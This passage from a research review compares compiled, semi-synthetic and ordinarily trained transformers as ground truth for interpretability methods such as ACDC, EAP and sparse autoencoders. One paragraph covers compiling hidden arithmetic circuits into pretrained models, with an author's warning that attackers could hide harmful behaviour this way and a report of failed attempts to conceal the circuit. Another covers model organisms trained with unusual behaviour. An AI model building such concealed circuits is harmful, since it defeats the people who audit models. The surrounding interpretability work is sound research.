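After checking that a network could learn each circuit alone, they combined the circuits. Every input starts with an extra token that names the task, and one otherwise unused attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits share MLP layers but not attention heads. Swaps between tasks could change the task token so that the network had to check the parentheses in a string of letters. In such cases, they replaced the letters with random parentheses before running the compiled-style model that supplies the target output.

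They ran out of time before testing whether any neurons had become polysemantic. Tasks that share a layer may still use separate neurons if the layer is wide enough. They note that superposition would require many more tasks or a narrower network. Their networks therefore show that SIIT can train several circuits into the same components, but not that it reproduces the overlap that makes language models hard to interpret.

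While choosing tasks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the InterpBench networks available at the time and concluded that some tasks didn't work as intended and that others were "pure memorization". They considered five tasks the most robust, including frac_prevs and the two on which they based their letter tasks. They don't say which tasks they count as memorisation, but several of the main ones, such as checking whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, need only a lookup for each token. So do many of the later ones, such as cubing each number or checking whether it is prime. A single MLP layer can compute the whole task in these cases, so the benchmark has less variety than one would expect from 86 networks.

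### Who is at fault when an autoencoder fails?

Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted to use their networks to test sparse autoencoders, but saw a problem with interpreting the results. If an autoencoder finds no feature for a variable that the circuit should compute, the autoencoder may have missed it, or SIIT may not have made the network work as intended. They call this "a bit of a chicken-and-egg problem" and do not solve it.

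The problem is worse here than with compiled networks, where researchers know the direction of every variable because the compiler assigned it. SIIT checks only that swapping a whole component has the right effect. In the parentheses task, a network could pass every swap while storing the running total as a single number, as a separate direction for each value, or in a form that no single direction captures. An autoencoder could therefore describe the network correctly even if its features didn't match the researchers' list.

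Linear probes could narrow down the cause. Because the program gives the correct value of every variable on every input, researchers could train a probe to read the variable from the component's output. They could then change the output along the probe's direction and check whether the network's answer changes as it would in the circuit. If it does, the network stores the variable along that direction and uses it, so an autoencoder that finds no trace of it has missed something real. If no linear probe works, the network's training may have failed, or the network may store the variable in a way that neither linear probes nor autoencoders can detect.

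## How untidy trained transformers really are

Compiled and semi-synthetic networks are unrealistic only to the extent that ordinary training produces something messier. Critics of these networks can cite trained weights that do nothing useful and circuits that change from one search to the next, while defenders can cite small trained transformers that run programs of a few lines. Both kinds of evidence come mostly from networks far smaller than current language models.

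### Connections that don't help

When features share dimensions, the weights between them also contain interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the resulting connections, which exist only because the features' directions overlap. For example, a network might only have to copy the three features A, B and C, which share two dimensions at 120 degrees. Multiplying the weights that write the features by the weights that read them gives the virtual weights, which are the total connections from each feature to itself and to the others. Each feature's connection to itself is 1, as it should be, but every other connection is -0.5, although copying B has nothing to do with A. Removing the connection from A to B would correct the reading of B when both are on.

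A compiled network has no such connections unless researchers compress it.

Olah and colleagues define an interference weight in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the difference between the virtual weights and the weights that an uncompressed network would have learned. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it on its own does not raise the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are.

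Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The copies agreed on the useful weights, but their interference weights were unrelated. In a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seemed to in a small language model. Discarding small weights therefore doesn't remove the interference. The researchers ask readers to treat all this like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

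### Interference in a trained transformer

A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provided firmer evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, they described the MLP layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then computed the virtual weights between all tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

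They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a weight changes the output probabilities, in either direction. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss on average, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any influence this weight has makes the prediction worse, but it rarely has much because other contributions outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". The direct path from tokens to outputs bypasses the transcoder, so badly chosen features can't explain the result.

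Some large weights are helpful, however. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text favour tokens that begin Chinese characters.

Turner and colleagues estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. About 48 per cent helped on average and 13 per cent had no effect. The remaining roughly 40 per cent did harm on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In total, the helpful weights in the sample contributed about 13 times as much as the harmful ones took away.

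Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original network. Most of the virtual weights therefore have little effect on the loss, but removing them doesn't leave a small circuit. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would need fewer weights. They also stopped training while the loss was still falling, so the proportions might differ in a fully trained network.

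Following the largest weights is a reasonable way to find the circuit in a compiled network, because large weights are there to implement the program. In this trained network, doing this would lead from "IN" to "utions".

### Backup heads and interchangeable circuits

Ablating a component in a trained network can also mislead, because other components may take over its function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews earlier evidence of this. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the "Hydra effect", in which ablating important attention heads causes other heads to contribute more. The researchers who found the IOI circuit saw similar backup behaviour. Dutta and colleagues found that Meta's language model Llama-2 7B has several pathways that write the same answer at once, each using a different part of the text.

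The paper's own experiments test whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. The researchers used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task. The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should predict the sixth. The words came from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and from a mixed control set. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

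In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. This small but consistent gap could suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently.

To check whether the edges that appeared in only one condition were specialised, the researchers added them to the edges that appeared in all five. The added edges helped with the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own, depending on the model, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

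The tests can detect a real difference. The researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and in those six the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

One result fits less well. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, the difference was mostly reversed.

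Some of the variation comes from ACDC itself, since small differences in the data can change which of two equivalent edges it keeps. But this can only happen in a network with equivalent edges, and frac_prevs has none.

How similar two circuits look also depends on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from transformers that predict the next step of a short logical proof, and compared an ordinary network with one trained with 75 per cent of its weights kept at zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the overlap between heads fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

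Redundancy is a problem for any answer key that lists edges. If two sets of edges do the same job equally well, a key that lists only one will count the other as wrong. A method's score on a compiled network doesn't show how the method would perform on a network with several correct answers.

### Trained transformers that reduce to short programs

A transformer with messy weights and redundant edges can still implement a simple algorithm. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* looks for such algorithms by reversing what Tracr does. The researchers trained small transformers in the usual way, each on one task, and translated them into a version of RASP that allows graded attention.

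The first step rewrites the network as a program with a separate variable for every path information can take through it. This program becomes far too long to read as layers are added. A one-layer transformer with four heads gives 56 lines, and a four-layer one gives more than 16 million. The second step removes every line that doesn't affect the answers, then replaces learned matrices with simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position", where it can. The researchers counted a translation as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

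Those two networks had both learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and both reduced to three lines. A head averages over the tokens to get each character's share, and the network outputs the character with the largest share. This is close to frac_prevs, which computes the share of a single character.

A network that copies strings with no repeated tokens was reduced to two attention steps. The first step records the previous token at each position. The second finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token and copies the token at that position. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this in language models and called them induction heads.

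Trained transformers don't always learn programs that a programmer would have written. The sorting network writes out the numbers one at a time. To find the next one, a head attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than the current one and gradually less to larger ones, and an MLP layer then picks the strongest candidate. Tracr's sort_unique instead uses all-or-nothing attention to work out each number's position in the sorted output.

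Success depended largely on whether a network trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens could handle inputs of up to 150. The table shows the best network for each task.

| Tasks | Handled longer inputs | Of these, translated | Did not handle longer inputs | Of these, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were binary addition, copying strings with repeated tokens, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. In the formal-language tasks, the network had to predict which symbols could come next under a fixed rule. Five of these networks were perfect on longer inputs, but the method failed to translate them because they relied on layer normalisation in a way that its linear substitute couldn't reproduce.

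Six other networks are stronger evidence of untidiness. They were almost perfect on inputs of familiar length but did badly on longer ones. The researchers could translate three of them into programs when the programs only had to match the networks on familiar lengths. The other three got the right answers in a way too complex for the method to simplify. High accuracy on a simple task therefore doesn't guarantee a simple algorithm. The table probably also makes ordinary training look tidier than it is, because the researchers trained many versions for each task and kept the one that did best on longer inputs.

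They also trained ten networks to find the most frequent character, starting from different random weights. Once they removed the unneeded parts, the networks had seven different graphs but only one program among them. The pattern was similar within single models in the Pythia experiments, where the edges varied much more than the computation. Results on other tasks were less uniform, and seven successful translations of a harder copying task gave seven graphs and four programs.

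### The price of readable weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the weights themselves tidy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers to predict Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components that could perform it with every other component held at its average value. At any level of task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

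The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, much as frac_prevs averages is_x, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests that they use a similar algorithm even though their weights are much harder to read.

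Even these networks aren't as tidy as compiled ones. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. In harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several components that also do other things. Turner and colleagues mention a replication in which Drori found that such small, readable circuits can misrepresent what the network computes.

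Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They think such networks are unlikely ever to match leading models.

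This suggests that ordinary networks gain something from their dense weights. The extra compute that sparse networks need doesn't measure that gain directly, though, because part of it is due to inefficient training that leaves many neurons unused, and to software that doesn't take advantage of the weights that are zero.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary network. The ordinary network's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A test on a different signal had a weaker effect, and they describe the results as preliminary.

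### From small networks to language models

A network with untidy weights can still implement a simple program. The method for translating transformers into RASP describes a computation in terms of tokens and positions, and absorbs the directions that represent them into the program's matrices. A network can therefore store its variables along overlapping directions, with few weights near zero, and still reduce to a three-line program. This makes the critics' claims about weights and representations compatible with the defenders' claims about algorithms.

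The evidence about weights probably generalizes best, because interference follows from having more features than dimensions, which researchers generally expect of language models. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. But nobody has measured how many of those weights are harmful, and the proportions from a one-layer network may not apply.

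The evidence about representations is less direct. Interference weights imply that features overlap, and circuits shrink when training forces most weights to zero, but neither fact shows how an ordinary language model stores a particular variable. The linear maps between sparse and ordinary networks could help answer that, but so far researchers have tried them only on small models and simple signals.

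The evidence that trained transformers learn simple algorithms comes from networks with at most four layers, each trained on a single task. The researchers who translated these networks think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because its training data is so varied, but might contain short programs for particular tasks. Copying is the best candidate for such a program. In the Pythia models, 85 to 100 per cent of the two-step copying mechanism lay in the edges that appeared in all five conditions.

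But those edges alone recovered 71 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest, which needed many more of the edges that appeared in some conditions but not others. Even for a task with a known two-step solution, a compiled program would leave out much of what the larger models depend on.

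## How close semi-synthetic models come to trained ones, and what stays different

Training a network to follow a known circuit is worthwhile only if the result resembles an ordinary trained network and still contains the circuit. These requirements can conflict because the losses that enforce the circuit also keep the network from learning whatever solution gradient descent would otherwise have found. Gupta and colleagues checked both requirements, mainly on the first 16 InterpBench networks that follow RASP programs.

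### Two measures of resemblance

The first measure compares weights. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues counted how often weights of each size occur in the first MLP layer's output matrix. They compared the resulting histograms using the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the two networks' shares of weights in each size range. Identical histograms give 0. Suppose we use only two ranges, near zero and everything else, and 30 per cent of a trained network's weights are near zero. A network with 95 per cent near zero has a divergence of 1.50 from it, while one with 35 per cent has a divergence of 0.006.

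The second measure compares behaviour. At each of many ACDC thresholds, Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of every component that ACDC rejected with that component's average output, then recorded the network's accuracy. They did this for different kinds of network on the same tasks and calculated how closely the accuracies correlated.

The table compares each kind of network with an ordinarily trained one. The divergence is for frac_prevs, and the correlation is averaged over five tasks.

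| Network | KL divergence of weights | Correlation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

On both measures, the semi-synthetic networks are much closer to trained ones than the compiled network is. However, the first figure describes only one matrix in one task, and a histogram ignores each weight's position in the matrix.

Two networks can therefore have identical histograms but store their variables differently. Suppose one network stores two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (-0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0, so the features don't interfere. Another network uses (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, -0.8). These are the same four numbers in a different order, but the dot product is -0.28, so the features interfere. When only the first feature is on, with value 1, the second feature is read as -0.28 instead of 0.

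Some of the similarity may also come from the random weights that gradient descent starts with in all three kinds of trained network. If training changes most of those weights only slightly, the histograms will look alike whatever the networks have learned. The comparison doesn't include an untrained network, which would show how much of the match this explains. *Position* (2026) suggests the same control for interpretability methods, because sparse autoencoders and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output) give plausible results even on untrained networks.

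The correlation comes closer to what a circuit-finding method would encounter, but it isn't affected by how high the accuracy is. If a trained network scores 100, 80, 60 and 40 per cent at four thresholds and another network scores half as much at each, their correlation is 1. Accuracy also tends to fall in any network as ACDC rejects more of it, which may explain why even compiled networks reach a correlation of 0.57. Gupta and colleagues partly address the first problem by comparing average accuracies on all 16 tasks. The SIIT and ordinarily trained networks were again the most alike.

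### Why plain IIT looks more realistic

IIT networks are slightly more similar to trained ones than SIIT networks are. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because IIT places no restrictions on components outside the circuit, which can therefore influence the output. If they are right, SIIT's restrictions make its networks a little less realistic but make the known circuit a more accurate ground truth.

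But they warn that the differences are too small to support substantial claims. The divergences differ by 0.04 on one matrix, and the correlations by 0.06 over five tasks. The comparison doesn't include the correlation between two ordinarily trained networks with different starting weights, which would be a useful baseline. SIIT and IIT networks correlate with each other at only 0.79, so a gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

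For these comparisons, Gupta and colleagues gave the semi-synthetic and trained networks the same architecture as the compiled one and matched each component to its exact counterpart. The released InterpBench networks have a different architecture, with additional heads outside the circuit. The figures therefore show what the training procedure can achieve, but are only indirect evidence of how realistic the released networks are.

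Researchers who work with model organisms, which are language models trained to have a known unusual behaviour, measure realism differently. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests whether another language model can distinguish the altered model's written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's. If the judging model is right only about half the time, the reasoning looks natural. The paper also checks the altered model's activations for traces of the special training, because an obvious trace would give some interpretability methods an unfair advantage. InterpBench has no comparable test of activations.

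Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show why such tests matter. They made 61 model organisms from two small language models, using seven training techniques. The training objective, among other things, strongly affected how easily interpretability methods could find each model's unusual behaviour, and more realistic training often made it harder to find. All 61 started as ordinary language models, so their weight histograms would probably have looked realistic with all seven techniques.

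### Whether the circuit is still there

The answer key for a semi-synthetic network is based on the assumption that components outside the circuit don't affect the network's answers. To check this, Gupta and colleagues ablated one component at a time and counted how often the answer changed. The assumption largely held under resample and mean ablation. In 14 of the 16 networks, ablating any one outside component changed no more than about 1 per cent of answers. The highest figure was 9 per cent, for a component in frac_prevs. Most components inside the circuits changed a large share of the answers when ablated, and many changed all of them under resample ablation.

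One circuit component had no effect in the network that simply copies its input. The answer key still includes it, so a method that leaves it out gets a lower score. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines circuits in a way that allows components that contribute nothing to the output, so both this key and a shorter one without the component are correct under that definition.

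Zero ablation gave worse results. The most extreme case was a network that calculates the fraction of opening parentheses so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Zeroing the median component outside its circuit changed 75 per cent of answers, and at least one such component changed all of them when zeroed. In a network that looks for spam keywords, zeroing a component inside the circuit changed nothing, while zeroing one outside it changed 10 per cent of answers. In half of the networks, however, no component outside the circuit had any effect.

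Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the circuits or zero ablation are at fault. They report that most of the outside components with large effects had small outputs that varied little. This suggests zero ablation is at fault, because the strictness loss allows constant outputs. But one of their examples, a head in frac_prevs that changed 42 per cent of answers, had an output that varied considerably, with an average size of 1.51 and a spread of 0.55. They also say they don't fully understand the role of some outside components, such as the last MLP layer in a network that counts words by length.

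### Removing everything outside the circuit

A more demanding test is to ablate all the components outside the circuit at once. If the circuit performs the task alone, the network should still give the right answers. The table shows the results for five of the 16 networks.

| Task | Most answers changed by mean-ablating one outside component | Accuracy with all of them mean-ablated | Accuracy with all of them zeroed |
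|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens | 9% | 0% | 13.1% |
| Fractions of parentheses | 0% | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Copying the input | 1% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Removing consecutive repeats | 0% | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Finding spam keywords | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |

The first two networks output numbers, and the other 14 choose between categories. With mean ablation, those 14 kept between 63 and 100 per cent accuracy, with an average of 86 per cent.

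Gupta and colleagues think the test is too harsh. They count a numerical answer as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. When they raised this limit to 0.25 for frac_prevs, accuracy rose from 0 to 84.1 per cent, and at 0.5 it reached 98.9 per cent. They add that ablating many components at once can push a network's activations far outside their normal range, and they expect realistic models to have the same problem.

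The relaxed figures are weaker evidence than they look. The correct outputs all lie between 0 and 1, so a network that always output 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. Even the figure for a tolerance of 0.25 isn't far above what a network could achieve without using its input. If a quarter of the tokens are "x", a network that always output 0.24 would be off by less than 0.25 about 72 per cent of the time over the first four positions.

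A less favourable explanation is that the outside components do contribute to the answer, but each contributes too little for the single-component test to detect. Suppose a network has eight of them, and mean-ablating any one shifts the answer by 0.03. Each shift is below the 0.05 limit, so the test records no effect. If all the shifts go in the same direction, ablating the eight together moves the answer by 0.24. Something similar can happen in a network that chooses between categories, where small changes in the scores can together change which category scores highest even if none does so alone.

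Accuracy falls under mean ablation, so the outputs of at least some outside components must vary, and the rest of the network must be sensitive to this variation, at least when the outside components are all ablated together. If their outputs were constant, replacing each with its average would change nothing.

Both explanations may be partly right. One way to separate them would be to give all the outside components their values from a single other input, since those values occur together in normal operation. The original training swapped only one outside component at a time, so it never covered this case. The 69 later networks may do better, because their training swapped about half of the outside components at once. For the 16 earlier networks, the key is a good guide to which single components matter under resample ablation, but it is less certain that the circuit is sufficient for the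 task.

Tan and colleagues kept eight of 30 candidates. Of the rest, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. They also excluded one released InterpBench network as defective. Researchers who train networks this way therefore have to check each one.

### What still differs from a language model

The most obvious difference is size. The InterpBench network for IOI has six layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Granite 4.2 3B, a small language model by current standards, has 40 layers and 2,560 dimensions. The largest network on which Tan and colleagues evaluated their method has 1,520 edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 Small.

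Each network also performs only one task. Mueller and colleagues say the tasks are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of the networks duplicate the circuits of eight others if the distinction between a head's query, key and value inputs is ignored. Without these duplicates and the defective network, the 84 networks based on RASP programs contain at most 35 different circuits.

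Each network also performs only one small task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The networks are trained on random sequences, which lack the patterns of text that influence which features share dimensions in a language model. Networks trained on several circuits at once, like those of Anders and Garriga-Alonso, could come closer, but nobody has shown that they contain superposition.

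The training losses that make the ground-truth circuit reliable also penalise backup heads, so semi-synthetic models lack redundancy by design. In GPT-2 Small, where researchers have identified backup heads, Gupta and colleagues found that swapping one component of the IOI circuit changed only about 3 per cent of answers on average. Gupta and colleagues' own networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained until practically every swap gave the right result.

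Finally, the training fixes a circuit only at the level of whole heads and MLP layers. Researchers can use the answer key to confirm that the third head in a layer averages is_x, but they need another check to confirm that a method has found the direction of is_x. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks to follow circuits made of smaller parts, such as subspaces, so that the answer key would cover such findings too.

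### Circuits compiled into pretrained language models

Another way to get a larger and more realistic test network would be to insert a known circuit into an existing language model. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) did this in *Tracr-Injection* by distilling three RASP algorithms into a pretrained model. The training created a subspace of the residual stream from which they could read the programs' variables. This shows that the variables are present, but the rest of the model may still contribute to the computation. Their purpose was to give language models algorithms that transformers can run but rarely learn from text.

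In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication directly into two small language models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, with no further training. In one test with numbers of up to six digits, Granite's accuracy rose from 24.7 to 96.7 per cent and Qwen's from 73.7 to 99.7 per cent. The models' performance on language tasks hardly changed.

The method widens the residual stream, from 2,560 to 3,700 dimensions in Granite, and places the circuit in the new dimensions. The old weights don't read the new dimensions, but both models use a form of layer normalisation that divides the vector by the square root of its average squared coordinate. Adding 1,140 coordinates close to zero lowers that average, so the old coordinates would come out too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying them by √(2560/3700), or about 0.83. Without the correction, Granite's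 perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 42 to 82.

The language model around the circuit has the untidiness that semi-synthetic networks lack, including a form of redundancy. When Sah switched the new circuit off, Qwen still solved 73.3 per cent of the problems using its original weights. A method that measured the circuit's role only by the drop in accuracy without it would therefore underestimate that role.

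But the circuit itself is as tidy as any that Tracr produces. It has its own coordinates, and its nonzero weights equal less than 0.06 per cent of the model's original parameter count. It was inactive on all 11,134 inputs that weren't meant to trigger it. A researcher could find it just by noticing that the model is wider than its official specification.

In Sah's experiments, the obvious ways to hide the circuit didn't work. When Sah cleared space for it within the original 2,560 dimensions, Granite still did the arithmetic, but its perplexity on one set of texts rose from 14 to 1,743, because the model was using those dimensions for something else. Rotating the coordinates by 30 degrees ruined both the arithmetic and the language, because the normalisation step, which Tracr models lack, scales each coordinate separately.

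Sah's stated aims are to make arithmetic reliable without an external calculator and to understand language models better. Sah also warns that an attacker could hide harmful behaviour in the same way. Sah doesn't offer these models as tests of interpretability methods, but they could serve as an easy test of whether a method works at all on a model with billions of parameters. They don't contradict the prediction by Lindner and colleagues that nobody will compile a full language model, because Sah compiled only the arithmetic.

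### Networks that AI agents write

AI agents can now write a network's weights without a compiler or gradient descent. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named this method "weight-space programming" in a blog post on 2 November 2026. In their demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights for game-playing networks that started with all weights set to zero. These networks played better than ones trained for 100 million steps.

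In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents build transformers without any training, for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and four language tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on the algorithmic tasks produced networks that were perfect on 2,000 new examples. The agents then kept simplifying the networks, and the smallest ones that were still perfect had a median of 166 parameters.

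These networks are deliberately even less like trained ones than Tracr's are, because the instructions called for weights that people can understand. A separate session of the model could rebuild each algorithmic network with perfect accuracy from a description of at most 200 words. The greatest common divisor network, for example, repeats one block of three neurons 1,000 times, each time replacing two numbers with the smaller one and their difference.

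The language tasks are more interesting as possible test cases because no exact program exists for a compiler to translate. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive has one neuron for each of 1,515 handwritten word patterns. An attention layer then detects earlier words such as "not" and reverses positive evidence that follows them. This goes beyond the usual RASP exercises, but Mehta and colleagues say that current agents only combine mechanisms they already know and can't yet write deep hierarchies of features. These networks therefore contain only familiar mechanisms, as compiled networks do.

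*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about networks that agents wrote for an unpublished game, calling them "programs in network form". Its experiments also suggest that gradient descent would not have produced such networks. The same architectures failed when the researchers trained them from scratch, and a single standard training update destroyed most of one written network's ability to play. Semi-synthetic networks have the advantage here because gradient descent produced them.

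Neither paper presents its networks as tests of interpretability methods. Mehta and colleagues want models that scientists can read, especially models that predict brain activity. They also suggest using written networks to approximate and explain trained ones, and hope the written networks will improve on the toy models in current interpretability research. But a network written to explain a trained model would need checking against that model, so it couldn't provide independent ground truth for testing interpretability methods.

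Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, come closer to testing interpretation. In some of their 42 tasks, agents must work out from the weights alone what a network learned to do, or find the induction heads in a transformer. *WeightBench* rotates and reorders the networks' hidden dimensions, without changing their outputs, to stop agents from relying on memorised positions. The best agent scored 0.928 out of 1 on these reading tasks. However, the scores measure the performance of AI agents, not of interpretability methods in general, and the networks the agents read got their weights from training.

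## Whether more realistic test models change the verdict on methods

Researchers use test networks largely to decide which methods to trust. If methods ranked in the same order on compiled and realistic networks, the tidiness of compiled networks would do little harm. An ideal comparison would run the same methods on compiled, semi-synthetic and ordinarily trained networks for the same tasks, and score them the same way. Each published comparison covers only part of this.

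### Five methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on the first 16 InterpBench networks that follow RASP programs. ACDC deletes an edge if ablating it barely changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns by gradient descent which parts to switch off. They tested one version that switches off components and another that switches off edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating each edge, for all edges at once, by multiplying the change in the edge's signal by the gradient of the loss with respect to that signal. Its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points, here ten, between the normal and ablated states.

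The table compares each method's area under the ROC curve with ACDC's. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues call an effect large if it is above 0.71 and less than small if it is below 0.56.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
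| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC did much better than plain EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. But on the network that checks whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat it, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

The second row looks odd, because a difference too small to count as an effect is statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues say they used a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but with 16 networks and an effect size of 0.541, such a test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The reported values fit a test that compares the methods network by network, which can detect a small lead if it is consistent enough. ACDC's lead over the edge version is therefore probably real but of little practical importance. The last row doesn't establish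 their other conclusion, that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, because 16 networks may be too few to reveal a difference.

### Whether realism made the difference

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing on five circuits, two of them in compiled networks, and found the methods competitive. Gupta and colleagues got a clearer result with InterpBench, which they present as evidence of what the new benchmark adds. But in the earlier comparison, ACDC had already come first on all three trained tasks when it used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. InterpBench mostly strengthened that ranking, and testing 16 networks instead of five would have helped even if all of them had been compiled.

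Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. The component version of subnetwork probing doesn't select edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as selected whenever the method kept the components at both ends. The same rule had lowered the method's scores on compiled networks. When subnetwork probing selects edges directly, it scores almost as well as ACDC.

Only one of their experiments compares how well a method recovers the known circuit in compiled and semi-synthetic networks. ACDC identified edges at least as well in the compiled version for all but five tasks, and components at least as well for almost all. This suggests that circuits in semi-synthetic networks are somewhat harder to find. But the experiment covers only ACDC, so it can't show whether the ranking of methods would change, which would require some methods' performance to drop more than others'.

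One clear advantage of the more realistic networks is that they can distinguish the methods, which the two standard compiled circuits can't. However, a difference between methods may come from a peculiarity of the networks.

### The small-gradient problem

One such peculiarity is the very small gradients in Gupta and colleagues' networks, which they tentatively attribute to near-perfect training. They suggest this is one reason subnetwork probing and plain EAP, which both rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which measures the effect of each ablation directly.

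A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and the right one leads by 10 points, so the network is almost certain. The cross-entropy loss is close to zero and nearly flat. Ablating an important edge turns the lead into a deficit of 10 points, which raises the loss to about 10. Plain EAP multiplies the 20-point change by the gradient at the start, about 0.000045, and predicts an increase of only 0.0009. EAP-IG also takes the gradient at steps along the way, where the network is less certain. Over ten evenly spaced steps, the average gradient is 0.5, which gives the correct increase of 10.

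But small gradients alone don't lower the area under the ROC curve, because that area depends only on how a method ranks the edges. If every estimate were 10,000 times too small, the ranking would stay the same. To lower it, the gradients have to shrink more for some edges than for others. This can happen when a head attends almost entirely to one position, because the gradient through its attention scores then nearly vanishes while the gradient through the information it copies doesn't.

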